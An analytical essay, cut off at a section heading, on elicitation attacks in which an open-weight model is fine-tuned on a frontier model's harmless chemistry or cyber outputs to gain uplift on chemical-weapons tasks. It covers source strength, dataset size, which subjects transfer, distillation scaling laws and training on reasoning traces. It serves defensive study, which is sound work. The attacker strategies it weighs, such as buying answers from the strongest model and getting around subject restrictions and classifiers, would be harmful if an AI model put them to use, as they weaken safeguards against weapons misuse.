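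The bottom right cell of the table would be the most useful one for a developer deciding how to protect Claude 4 Opus, because it would show how much worse things would be if attackers could also train on the model's harmful answers. The developer can't choose between Opus's harmless answers and an older model's harmful ones, so comparing those two doesn't help. If harmful data always added 17 points, the missing figure would be about 88%. If harmless data were always two-thirds as effective as harmful data, it would be about 107%, and losing the safeguard would add 36 points, about twice as many as before. In both cases, a better source model makes harmless data more dangerous without making the safeguard less valuable.

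### Release order and capability

According to the paper, the attack improves as the source model becomes more capable, but the series compares models by release date. Newer models are usually better at chemistry, but they also differ in other ways. The step to Claude 4 Opus, for example, changes both generation and size, because Opus is Anthropic's larger and more expensive line of models and Sonnet is its middle one. Each source also wrote its own questions, so part of the gain may come from better questions rather than better answers.

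The instructions to the source model weren't quite constant either. Claude 4 Opus had an output classifier that blocked many of the harmless chemistry questions, and the team changed the instructions slightly for that model alone. Other small choices in building a dataset have had visible effects. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the source throughout, changing only how the team selected the harmless chemicals moved APGR between about 30% and 44%. That range is less than half of the rise from 38.8% to 71.1%, so such differences are unlikely to explain the whole rise, but they could easily explain a smaller step between neighbouring models.

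The grader's blind spots are another reason for caution, since a student trained on a newer model's outputs might write procedures that look more professional without being more correct. The team's comparison with chemists doesn't rule this out, because the fine-tuned student in that trial was trained on outputs from the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Research on harmless distillation is mixed on whether stronger sources produce better students. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) paired many sources with many students on reasoning problems, and neither a source's size nor its own reasoning scores reliably predicted how much a student improved. Sources with 671 billion and 235 billion parameters often did worse than QwQ-32B, which has 32 billion. The best source for one student was often not the best for another. A series with one main student, Llama 3.3 70B,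 can't show whether the best source varies by student. Llama 3.3 70B also gained more from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's data than any other student in the main experiment.

The results in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) fit the chemistry series better. In most of the paper's mathematics tests, fine-tuning on a stronger model's worked solutions made the student worse. But fine-tuning helped on most of 15 reasoning tasks where the sources outscored the students by more than 30 percentage points on average. Where one source was much better than the other on these tasks, its students did at least as well as the other's. The weapons tasks resemble this second group, since the only ones kept were those on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet clearly beat the student. However, the results come mostly from single runs on small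 test sets, so those for individual tasks are uncertain.

Kajitsuka and colleagues also looked at why the stronger source helped. They kept only correct solutions, so a stronger source supplied more training examples. When they restricted both sources to problems both had solved, much of the advantage disappeared. The stronger source had helped mainly by solving more problems, and its explanations were not much better to learn from.

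Something similar may have happened in the chemistry series, although Kaunismaa and colleagues used a fixed set of chemicals and did not check whether the procedures were correct. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 60% of 5,000 procedures right and Claude 4 Opus 85% (both figures are invented), the student would train on 4,250 correct procedures instead of 3,000, and on far fewer wrong ones. But once a source gets nearly all the harmless questions right, a better one can add little in this way unless the questions also get harder. An attacker could ask harder questions, but a 70-billion-parameter student might not learn as much from the answers.

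No one seems to have published a test of the attack with a source model from 2026. The newest Anthropic source with a reported figure, Claude 4 Opus, is well over a year old, and frontier models have improved a great deal since. Two or three models are too few to show whether the student's gains will continue or level off, though extending the line from 38.8% to 71.1% would put it past Claude 3.5 Sonnet within another year. A new test would have to grade the source models on the same tasks to show whether the student was getting closer to the frontier as well as improving.

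## What happens when the dataset grows, and which data help

An attacker has to wait for someone else to release a better source model, but can enlarge the training set at any time by sending more questions. Kaunismaa and colleagues find this particularly concerning because attackers "can simply spend more to increase performance". In their results, more data improved performance on some of the weapons tasks but not on others. The subject of the answers also mattered a great deal.

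### From 500 examples to 10,000

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a dataset covering 10,000 harmless organic chemicals, and the team fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B separately on random subsets of different sizes. On three of the eight weapons tasks, Llama was still improving at 10,000 examples, but on some of the others it had stopped improving by about 500.

An average over tasks does not show this split. In the invented scores below, three tasks gain five points of PGR each time the dataset doubles, and five gain nothing.

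| Examples | Each improving task | Each flat task | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 25% | 20% | 21.9% |
| 2,000 | 30% | 20% | 23.8% |
| 4,000 | 35% | 20% | 25.6% |
| 8,000 | 40% | 20% | 27.5% |

The average rises by almost two points per doubling of the dataset, but no individual task improves at that rate. The extra 7,500 answers would double an attacker's PGR on an improving task and add nothing on a flat one.

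The improving tasks' scores form a straight line on a logarithmic axis, where each doubling of the dataset takes up the same distance. Returns are diminishing, even though the straight line can make them look steady. The first five-point gain took 500 extra answers and the last took 4,000, eight times as many. If the line flattens even on a logarithmic axis, returns are falling faster still and the task is approaching a plateau.

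Performance on a task can level off early either because the student already had the knowledge and a few hundred answers were enough to bring it out, or because the answers don't contain what the student lacks. The second explanation seems likely for at least two tasks, one mainly about a biological weapon and the other about synthesis. Both were among the three tasks with the least uplift, and neither was among the three that kept improving. Thousands of answers about organic chemistry probably didn't teach the student much biology.

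This early experiment lacks the usual length controls, and the team prepared its training answers by a different method, which changed their length considerably. Length could have a large effect on the scores. In a side experiment, one way of choosing the chemicals gave an APGR of 30.4% without length control and 47.0% once the team matched the answers to the length that the other method produces. The scores in the dataset-size experiment are therefore hard to compare with the 38.8% from the main experiment.

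The trend across dataset sizes is more trustworthy than the level of the scores, because answer length is less likely to explain it. Random subsets of one dataset have about the same average answer length at every size, and a student model probably needs only a few hundred examples to learn how long its answers should be. The trend is most doubtful for the laboratory safety task, which was one of the three that kept improving but also the task on which Llama's score depended most strongly on length.

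Students trained on more examples also trained for longer. The team's standard setup goes through the dataset four times whatever its size, so the student trained on 10,000 examples would have taken 20 times as many training steps as the student trained on 500. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) separates the effects of dataset size and training length for worked solutions to reasoning problems. With the total amount of training fixed, a 7-billion-parameter student averaged 10.6% on three benchmarks after seeing 6,400 examples once, and 26.1% after seeing 400 examples 16 times. If the same holds for chemistry, an attacker could get part of the benefit of a larger dataset by training for longer on a small one.

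### Dataset size in ordinary fine-tuning

In research on harmless tasks, the benefit of a larger dataset also varies. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), tripling the examples from 5,000 to 15,000 cut the student's prediction error on unseen text by about 20% for a dataset on leasing and 8% for one on security. Those figures were nearly the same for students of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, so the benefit depended mostly on the data. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter student on extracting information from text. A quarter of the training data brought most of the improvement, and the rest added little.

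The closest parallel to an elicitation attack is *TurtleAI* (2026), in which a model learned to write programs that draw pictures. Each round enlarged the dataset almost tenfold. The student kept improving on two test sets, but levelled off after the first round on a third, which differed in kind from the training data. An elicitation attack always has this kind of mismatch, so more data from the adjacent domain may keep making the student better at that domain without helping much with the harmful task. Still, three of the weapons tasks did improve up to 10,000 examples, so a mismatch doesn't always produce an early plateau.

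More data can even hurt performance. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 models to answer factual questions from memory. The models did best after training on only 240 examples and often did considerably worse after 1,920. Llama 3.3 70B also seems to have lost some chemistry knowledge during fine-tuning.

The best-known case for small datasets is *LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which fine-tuned a model on just 817 mathematics problems with carefully written solutions. The model scored 57.1% on AIME, a difficult American school competition, compared with 6.5% for an earlier model fine-tuned on about a hundred times as much data. Ye, Huang and colleagues argue that the model had already learned the mathematics in its original training and needed only a few good demonstrations of how to use it. A few demonstrations won't be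 enough if the model lacks the knowledge. Finding the 817 problems also took effort, as the team selected them from tens of millions of candidates, using strong models to discard the easy ones.

Adding more data sometimes helps more than selecting it carefully. In *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning* (2025), a student trained on 1,000 selected examples averaged 33.6% on hard mathematics questions, compared with 28.4% for one trained on 1,000 random examples. Doubling the number of examples to 2,000 gave a larger improvement, of about seven points, even though the selected examples were chosen for their similarity to the test questions. *From Macro to Micro* (2025) found that larger sets were generally better between 10,000 and 30,000 examples, but some smaller sets with more varied answers beat larger, more uniform ones.

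The choice of examples also mattered in the chemistry experiments, where APGR varied by about 14 points depending on how the team selected the chemicals. The team suspects that the source model writes more reliable procedures for some chemicals than for others, so a better selection contains fewer mistakes. But an attacker can't easily check the procedures for mistakes. Unlike a wrong answer to a mathematics problem, which is easy to detect if the correct one is known, a wrong chemical procedure may look fine until someone tries it.

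### Which subjects carry over

Kaunismaa and colleagues also varied the subject of the training data. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write a harmless dataset on each of several subjects, fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on each dataset, and graded the resulting models on the same eight weapons tasks. The table gives the results with standard errors.

| Subject of the harmless training data | APGR |
|---|---|
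| Organic chemistry, making chemicals | 33.7% ± 3.6 |
| Organic chemistry, other laboratory work | 28.6% ± 4.9 |
| Biology | 16.9% ± 4.1 |
| Inorganic chemistry | 11.2% ± 3.5 |
| Inorganic chemistry, making chemicals | 7.4% ± 3.4 |

The two organic chemistry datasets helped much more than any of the others, including general science and engineering. Most chemical weapons are organic compounds, so these two datasets are the closest in subject to the weapons tasks. The ranking within each kind of chemistry is less certain. The five-point difference between the two organic datasets is smaller than its standard error of about six points, and so is the four-point difference between the two inorganic datasets.

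Training on biology works surprisingly well, mostly because of the task about a biological weapon. If the student recovered 60% of the gap on that task, the other seven would average only 10.7%, about the same as for inorganic chemistry. Performance on the laboratory safety task improved relatively well whatever the training subject, since safe handling is common to many sciences. Kaunismaa and colleagues therefore describe these results as nuanced. With eight tasks that call for such different skills, the APGR for a subject partly reflects which tasks happened to be in the test.

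The boundaries between subjects are also somewhat arbitrary. The team described each subject to Claude and adjusted some descriptions until the resulting questions looked right to them. A different description of "inorganic chemistry" might have produced questions closer to the weapons tasks, or further from them.

### Style or skill?

A longstanding objection to distillation is that the student learns to sound like the source model without becoming more capable. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned open models with up to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's outputs. Human raters judged about 70% of the best student's answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. But on benchmarks of knowledge, coding and problem solving, the students trained on broad collections of conversations were no better than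 before, and more data of this kind didn't help. The students had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, and the raters had missed the factual mistakes in their answers.

The same thing could have happened in the weapons experiment, where a language model scored the text, but the subject comparison is good evidence against this. Claude's answers about inorganic chemistry were similar in length and format to its answers about organic chemistry. If the student had learned only a general style, both datasets should have produced about the same uplift, but the organic one produced three to five times as much. Some of the uplift from unrelated subjects must reflect shared skills such as laboratory safety, so general style probably accounts for less than those 7 to 17 points.

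The comparison doesn't rule out a narrower kind of imitation, in which the student learns the vocabulary of organic chemistry and its way of setting out a procedure, and impresses the judge without getting more of the chemistry right. A test with a definite correct answer avoids this problem. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) had an 8-billion-parameter student predict the products of harmless chemical reactions, and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the recorded product exactly. The untuned student got 1.2% right. A few examples in the prompt fixed the format of most of its answers, but its accuracy stayed between 1% and 2%. After training on 40,000 explanations written by an open-weight source model, Kimi K3, it got 31.0% right.

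This student clearly learned some chemistry, but it had two advantages that an elicitation attack lacks. The training data included the recorded product of every reaction, which Kimi K3 had access to while writing its explanations, so some of what the student learned came from the records and not from the source model. The test reactions were also of the same kind as the training reactions.

The student copied Kimi K3's style as well. Before fine-tuning, the student reconsidered its reasoning in every answer, with phrases such as "wait". Only 11% of Kimi K3's explanations included this kind of reconsideration, and after fine-tuning 13% of the student's did. Style and skill can be hard to separate, because a way of reasoning may help a model reach correct answers. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) suggests this about a student that had learned both DeepSeek R1's habits of wording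 and its reasoning ability. In the weapons experiment, too, learning to write out every step may be partly a change in style and still make a procedure more useful.

The results of Gudibande and colleagues fit this picture better than their title suggests. Fine-tuning a student on about 6,000 examples of one narrow kind of factual question sharply raised its accuracy on such questions, to near ChatGPT's. Their objection applies mainly to attempts to copy everything a source model can do. An elicitation attack has a much narrower aim, and the subject comparison suggests it works best with a narrow dataset.

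### How much would a developer have to restrict?

Kaunismaa and colleagues find the subject comparison somewhat promising for defenders, because a developer might only need to restrict the harmless subjects closest to the dangerous one. By their figures, however, if the developer restricted only questions about making organic chemicals, the attacker could turn to other laboratory work in organic chemistry and keep about 85% of the uplift (28.6 out of 33.7 points). Cutting the uplift by at least half would require restricting organic chemistry as a whole, which students and drug researchers use every day.

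Even that may not be enough, since the classifier-guarded system refused almost every ordinary chemistry question, yet fine-tuning on its other harmless answers still gave about the usual uplift. Useful chemistry evidently also appears in answers on subjects whose names don't suggest it. Restricting particular subjects to vetted users would harm the public less than blocking them for everyone, but deciding which subjects to restrict would be just as hard.

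### Can the attacker simply spend more?

Ten thousand answers is not a large number for an extraction campaign. According to CNAS, Google has documented one campaign with over 100,000 prompts. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimates that three campaigns reported by Anthropic yielded 150 to 400 billion tokens in total. The table compares these totals with the default dataset in the chemistry experiment.

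| Dataset | Tokens | Multiple of the chemistry dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Default chemistry dataset, 5,000 examples | 9.7 million | 1 |
| Largest dataset of Gudibande and colleagues | 150 million | 15 |
| DeepSeek-R1's fine-tuning data, as estimated by Epoch AI | 6.4 billion | 660 |
| Three commercial campaigns, as estimated by Lambert | 150 to 400 billion | 15,000 to 41,000 |

Nothing in the evidence supports extending the trend from the chemistry experiment to the scale of these campaigns. Going from 500 to 10,000 examples is a little over four doublings, and going from the default dataset to the campaigns is another 14 or 15. If every doubling added five points to the 38.8% from the main experiment, the student would overtake Claude 3.5 Sonnet after about 12 doublings, having trained only on Claude's answers. This is hard to believe, and tasks that had already levelled off at 500 examples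 have no upward trend to extend.

The content of the data would also change as the dataset grew. If the answers were as long as those in the default dataset, 150 billion tokens would be about 77 million answers. An attacker would run out of well-known chemicals long before that, and would have to either repeat questions or ask about obscure chemicals, on which the source model is less reliable. The commercial campaigns avoided this by covering many subjects and skills, but most of these would probably do little to improve performance on a chemical weapons task.

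Within the range that Kaunismaa and colleagues tested, buying more answers helps the attacker only on some tasks, and each additional point costs more. Spending more on each answer helped even less. A method that needed several times as many queries per answer raised APGR only from 47.0% to 49.4% after controlling for length, a difference that could easily be chance. Replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 4 Opus as the source of answers added 32 points with a dataset built around the same chemicals. An attacker with a fixed budget would probably do better to buy answers from the best available model than to buy many more from an older one.

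Tasks that level off early still pose a problem for defenders. If 500 answers already give most of the available uplift on such a task, limiting how many questions a customer can ask would hardly slow the attack, because a single student working through a chemistry course could ask that many.

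## Distillation scaling laws and the limit set by the student model

Llama 3.3 70B kept improving on the weapons tasks as its source models got better, but that result comes from one main student and only a few sources. Research on ordinary distillation covers far more pairs of models, and in some of them a stronger source produced a worse student. If this also happened in an elicitation attack, progress at the frontier would eventually stop helping an attacker who kept the same student. The amount of protection this offers depends on what sets the limit and how far today's open-weight models are from it.

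### A formula for the student's loss

A scaling law is a formula that predicts how good a model will be from quantities its developer can choose, such as the number of parameters and the amount of training text. Researchers fit the formula by training many models and measuring each one, usually by its loss. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A lower loss means better predictions. A loss of 2.5 corresponds to a typical probability of about 8%, and a loss of 2.0 to about 14%.

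Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, write the law for a model trained on ordinary text as

$$L(N, D) = E + \left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain however large *N* and *D* became, because text is partly unpredictable. The other letters are fitted constants. Each doubling of *N* shrinks the term *A*/*N*^α by the same percentage (about 25% in their fit), so each doubling lowers the loss by less than the one before, but always by some amount.

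The team, mostly at Apple, then looked for a similar law for distillation. They trained models with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens, and fitted the new law to 697 distillation runs. The students learned to match the source's full table of probabilities for each next token. In some runs the team kept the student fixed and varied both the size of the source and the length of its training. Only the source's loss turned out to matter. A large source with little training and a small source with a lot of training produced equally good students if their losses were the same. The law therefore describes the source by a single number:

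$$L_S = L_T + \frac{M}{L_T^{c_0}\,(1 + R)^{c_1 f_1}}$$

where

$$R = \left(\frac{L_T}{d_1 \tilde{L}_S}\right)^{1/f_1}, \qquad M = \left(A' N_S^{-\alpha'} + B' D_S^{-\beta'}\right)^{\gamma'}$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $L_S$ | Loss of the student after distillation |
| $L_T$ | Loss of the source model |
| $\tilde{L}_S$ | Loss the same student would reach by training on the same amount of ordinary text |
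| $N_S$ | Number of parameters in the student |
| $D_S$ | Number of tokens used for distillation |
| $M$ | Effect of the student's size and data on how well it copies the source |
| $R$ | Source's loss compared with the loss the student could reach alone |
| $A', B', \alpha', \beta', \gamma'$ | Fitted constants for the effect of student size and data |
| $c_0, c_1$ | Fitted constants for how strongly the source's loss affects the student |
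| $d_1, f_1$ | Fitted constants for where that effect changes and how abruptly |

In this formula, the student's loss is the source's loss plus a penalty for imperfect copying. A better source has a lower loss but raises the penalty, because its predictions are harder to match. Larger students and more data reduce the penalty. Since the penalty is always positive, the formula can't describe a student that beats its source, although Busbridge and colleagues observed some that did.

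### A stronger source that helps and then hurts

The table applies the published constants to two students, with 198 million and 1.82 billion parameters, each distilled on 128 billion tokens. The source sizes are based on the assumption that the source trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

| Source's loss | Approximate source size | Loss of the small student | Loss of the larger student |
|---|---|---|---|
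| 2.8 | 0.2 billion | 2.80 | 2.80 |
| 2.5 | 0.6 billion | 2.53 | 2.50 |
| 2.2 | 2.4 billion | 2.45 | 2.22 |
| 2.0 | 8 billion | 2.47 | 2.12 |

The small student copies the weakest source almost perfectly, so it ends up as bad as the source. As the source gets better, the small student improves until the source's loss falls to about 2.2, then gets slightly worse. The larger student still benefits from the last improvement in the source, and by the formula its turning point comes at a source loss of around 1.9. Without distillation, the two students would reach losses of 2.48 and 2.15, and the best source for each has a loss 10% to 15% lower than that.

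The rise from 2.45 to 2.47 is smaller than the law's typical prediction error of about 1%, so these numbers only illustrate the shape of the curve. The downturn also appeared in the training runs themselves, which is better evidence. In the table, a source that is too strong worsens the result far less than a source that is too weak or a small student does.

### Why size alone does not explain the capacity gap

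Busbridge and colleagues argue that the capacity gap, which researchers often describe as a difference in size, is a difference in learning ability. Learning ability includes both what a model could represent in principle and how much of that it learns in training. A source can therefore become too strong for a student by training for longer, without getting larger. In a small experiment with artificial data, as the team gave a source of fixed size more training examples, its student got better and then worse.

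They also prove that the effect can occur in a simplified mathematical setting. Suppose a task has 16 independent parts, each with a correct strength of 1, and the squares of a model's strengths can't add up to more than 9. A source that can represent only nine parts gets those nine exactly right. A better source can represent all 16 but has to set each one to 0.75, since 16 × 0.75² is 9. The total error (the square root of the summed squared errors) is 2.65 for the first source and 1.00 for the second. A student that can represent only the first nine parts has an error of 2.65 when it copies the first source and 2.75 when it copies the second, because it learns strengths of 0.75 instead of 1. The better source is less accurate on the nine parts the student can learn because it also represents the seven that the student can't.

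In this example, the harm depends on the source's limited budget. If the budget were large enough for the source to give all 16 parts the right strength, the student would still get its nine parts right, and its error would stay at 2.65 however good the source became. The argument gives more reason to expect that better sources will stop helping a student than that they will make it worse.

An earlier attempt at a rule, the "law of capacity gap", used size alone. In *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) found that the best source has about 2.5 times as many parameters as the student. They fitted the rule to models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, then tested it on larger ones. A 3-billion-parameter student scored 28.5% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, when distilled from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and 26.8% when distilled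 from the 13-billion-parameter version. But the team made each student by cutting parts out of its source, so the student of the larger source had also lost more of the original model.

There is little reason to trust the rule for a 70-billion-parameter student, where it would put the best source at about 175 billion parameters. Busbridge and colleagues treat the rule as a special case that applies when all the sources have had the ideal amount of training for their size, because size then determines loss.

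### Do stronger models teach better through text?

The students in these two studies trained on the source's probabilities, and it's unclear whether the capacity gap persists when a student trains only on text. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the gap may no longer be a concern in that case, because text carries much less of the source's knowledge. Busbridge and colleagues expect their broader findings to hold for text but say they can't be sure.

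The most useful test for this question is in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025). Li, Yue and colleagues fine-tuned ten students on solutions that either Qwen2.5 72B or the much weaker Qwen2.5 3B wrote for 7,500 mathematics problems. The table gives each student's average score on five mathematics tests.

| Student | Trained on the 72B model's solutions | Trained on the 3B model's solutions |
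|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.5 | 18.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.8 | 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.6 | 25.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 59.5 | 53.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.6 | 53.3 |

The stronger source was worse only for the three smallest students. Some of the differences are tiny, and a single question on AIME, one of the five tests, moves the average by about 0.7 points, so the overall pattern is clearer than any one row. Students with 7 billion parameters or more also learned better from a reasoning model's long, self-correcting solutions than from short ones, while all the smaller students learned better from the short ones.

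Llama 3.3 70B, the student in the chemistry series, gained 4.3 points from the stronger source, Qwen2.5 72B. This doesn't show how it would do with a current frontier model, because Qwen2.5 72B is only slightly larger than the student. But given this result, the downturn Li and colleagues found in very small students is weak evidence that an attacker's much larger student would show a similar one.

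Size may matter partly because larger models know more about the subject. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics benefited more from the strong source than the general model of the same size did. Li and colleagues conjecture that small students fail to learn from strong sources mainly because they know too little about the field. If so, a large open-weight model could still reach its limit early in a subject that its original training covered poorly. They also found that students with 3 billion parameters did better when trained on a mixture of solutions from the strong and weak sources than on either alone, so the mix of training data can shift the limit somewhat.

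### When benchmark scores pick the wrong source

Other studies found that weaker models taught better, for reasons that may have little to do with the student's capacity. In *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) compared 20 sources of training answers on five students with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters. Answers from Llama 3.1 70B produced better students than answers from Llama 3.1 405B, and Gemma 2 9B was a better source than Gemma 2 27B for almost every student. In a separate comparison, GPT-4 did worse than every open-weight source. One student trained on GPT-4's answers had an average win rate of 5.7% against reference models, compared with 16.2% when trained on answers from Qwen2.5 72B.

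This test measures general helpfulness, with a language model as the judge. Xu and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 lost because its answers were shorter and the judge preferred longer ones. If so, the loss would reflect the judge's preference rather than what the students learned. Xu and colleagues are also uncertain whether their results apply to mathematics or complex reasoning.

Their preferred explanation is compatibility. A student learns more easily from answers to which it already assigns a fairly high probability, and students did relatively well with sources from their own model family. The team built a score that combines the quality of a source's answers with their compatibility with the student. Its ranking of the sources had an average correlation of 0.89 with the true ranking, compared with 0.87 for the quality score alone, which comes from a model that predicts human preferences.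 Compatibility seems to matter, but on these figures it adds little to the quality score.

In a larger project, *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) found a similar reversal on tasks with definite answers. They ran more than a thousand experiments on how to build training data for reasoning, mostly with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student. QwQ-32B was the best teacher, even though DeepSeek-R1 beat it by 8% to 23% on three of the project's own tests of coding and science. After training on solutions to a set of mathematics questions, the student averaged 71.6% on mathematics tests with QwQ-32B's solutions and 64.8% with R1's. QwQ and the student come from the same developer, which may have helped. R1 was still the better teacher for science when the training questions were about code.

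Such reversals may not all reflect a capacity gap. R1's answers may have been too hard for the student, or QwQ may explain its reasoning in a way that suits this student. An attacker who can try several sources can keep the one that works best without knowing why it does, so a poor match between one frontier model and one student is only a modest obstacle.

A better source might help because it supplies more correct answers, as Kajitsuka and colleagues found on reasoning tasks. However, Guha and colleagues tried many ways of removing bad answers from the data, including checking them with another model, and none improved the student significantly over keeping everything. A student may learn a useful method from a solution that ends in a wrong number. This result may apply less well to chemistry, where an incorrect fact in a procedure could do more damage than a slip in arithmetic, but it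 weakens the idea that an attacker needs a way to check the source's answers.

### The imitation debate

The best-known case against distillation as a way to catch up comes from Gudibande and colleagues (2023), whose student models copied ChatGPT's style without its broad abilities. They traced the problem to the students, because moving to a larger student steadily improved benchmark results, while adding more of ChatGPT's outputs didn't. They argued that ChatGPT had learned far more in its original training than a fine-tuning dataset a thousand times smaller could pass on. They advised open-source developers to build better base models instead of imitating closed ones.

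Later work has shown that training on text alone can transfer far more ability than the earlier broad experiments suggested. Guha and colleagues trained their final 7-billion-parameter student on 1.2 million worked solutions in mathematics, code and science, with no reinforcement learning (a method that rewards a model for correct answers). It scored 53% on the 2025 AIME competition and 54% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, compared with 13% and 32% for the project's first model of that size. The gain came from changing the questions, the amount of data and the source together. The team had kept the 2025 competition out of the tests they used to choose their methods, and a student can't solve its problems just by sounding confident.

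This student was about half the size of the largest one in the 2023 study, so small size alone can't explain why the earlier students failed. The 2023 students also started from much older models and trained on a different kind of data. Public chatbot conversations contain little of the step-by-step work that a student needs to learn a technical skill. Gudibande and colleagues had succeeded with one narrow kind of question, and the later results extend that success to large and difficult fields.

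Their point about knowledge has held up better. The final student scored only 10.2% on the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions in many specialist subjects. This was slightly below the score of an older student of the same size that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. Training on more than a million solutions made the model much better at reasoning in the fields they covered, but apparently not at answering specialist questions in general.

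### From harmless distillation to elicitation attacks

The numbers in the distillation scaling law don't apply to elicitation attacks. The law's students were trained almost entirely by distillation, on billions of tokens, while an elicitation attack adds about ten million tokens to a model that has already finished training. Setting $D_S$ to ten million in the formula would describe a student trained on almost nothing else.

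Loss is also a poor guide to a narrow skill. Busbridge and colleagues measured it on ordinary English web pages, which contain very little text about laboratory procedures. If one token in 10,000 were about them, and fine-tuning lowered the loss on those tokens by a full point, a huge improvement, the average loss would fall by only 0.0001. A student could therefore reach its limit on general text and still have much to learn about one branch of chemistry, or the reverse.

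Most of the students in these studies are also small by current standards. Llama 3.3 70B is more than five times the size of the largest model behind the scaling law, and DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters. Larger students should be able to use stronger sources, but frontier sources have also grown more capable, and the outcome depends on how the two compare. Developers of closed models rarely publish the figures needed to place a particular student and source on the curve.

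The student's limit on how much a better source can add does seem to carry over. In the worked example, an attacker with the small student gains nothing by moving from the source with a loss of 2.2 to the one with 2.0. Replacing the student as well lowers the student's loss from 2.45 to 2.12. A better open-weight model would therefore help the attacker directly and also let them benefit from frontier models that were too strong for the old one.

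The downturn matters much less than the plateau, because an attacker does not have to train on the strongest model. If this year's model produces a worse student, the attacker can go back to answers collected from last year's. For a fixed student, the capacity gap could therefore stop the threat from growing but would not reduce it.

Where that plateau lies for a harmful task is unknown. Kaunismaa and colleagues varied the student and the source separately, but finding the plateau would require training both weak and strong students on both weak and strong sources, then grading them all on the same tasks. If the strong students gained more than the weak ones from each new source, that would be good evidence that progress in open-weight and frontier models reinforces each other.

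## Tests by developers: cyber skills and worst-case fine-tuning

Unlike most outside researchers, a developer can read its model's hidden reasoning, switch off its refusals and spend millions of dollars on training. OpenAI has published two studies that use these advantages. In one, from November 2026, it tested how much more cyber skill a student model gains when its training data includes the source model's reasoning. In the other, from August 2025, it tried to make an open-weight model as dangerous as possible before releasing it, to find out what an attacker could do with it afterwards.

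### Why reasoning traces are valuable training data

Most frontier models are now reasoning models. Developers of closed ones generally hide the full record of intermediate reasoning, called a reasoning trace, and show users a summary at most. Reasoning hidden this way is known as protected reasoning. OpenAI considers traces especially valuable as training data because they can contain information that the final answer leaves out. The Frontier Model Forum counts training on them among the most urgent forms of adversarial distillation.

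Suppose a user asks why a program crashes. The model's answer may name one faulty line and correct it. Its reasoning trace may also contain three other explanations, the test that ruled out each one, and the clue that led to the right line. Training a student model on the trace, rather than only on the answer, shows it how to search for faults as well as which line was wrong in this program. That method could work on other programs and could also help someone who wants to exploit their faults.

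### Two students with the same source

OpenAI started every training run from the same pretrained student model. Pre-training is the long first stage of training, which teaches a model language, broad reasoning and knowledge of the world (Lu, 2025, *On-Policy Distillation*). Later stages teach it to follow instructions or work through problems. OpenAI trained copies of this student on a source model's work on coding and defensive cybersecurity. One group trained on the source's exact reasoning traces. The other trained on what an ordinary user sees: the final answers, summaries of the reasoning, and the source's tool use (the commands it sends to other programs and the results it gets back).

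After this supervised fine-tuning, the students trained on exact traces usually did better on cybersecurity benchmarks. OpenAI then trained both groups further with reinforcement learning, and the advantage mostly disappeared. According to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, a Spanish news report, the exact-trace student was ahead only at the largest amount of compute tested, and the other student did better at smaller amounts. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* describes the advantage slightly more broadly, as persisting at "higher inference budgets". Neither report gives the size of the lead.

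An inference budget is the amount of computing a model may use while working on a task. A larger budget lets it reason for longer or try more approaches. OpenAI's result could simply reflect how long the two students' reasoning was. A student that has learned to imitate long traces may run out of budget before it finishes, while one that has learned from summaries reaches an answer sooner. With enough budget, the longer reasoning would give better results. This explanation is a guess, but it matters for judging the threat because an attacker who runs the student on their own machines chooses the budget. The largest budget is probably the most relevant for a patient, well-funded attacker. But if the lead appears only there, it rests on a single point at the edge of the tested range, and it could widen at larger budgets or turn out to be noise.

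OKdiario reports that OpenAI concluded that protecting the reasoning may limit the transfer of cyberattack capabilities. The result after supervised fine-tuning supports this well, but the result after reinforcement learning supports it only for a student model that uses a lot of compute on each task.

### What the comparison leaves out

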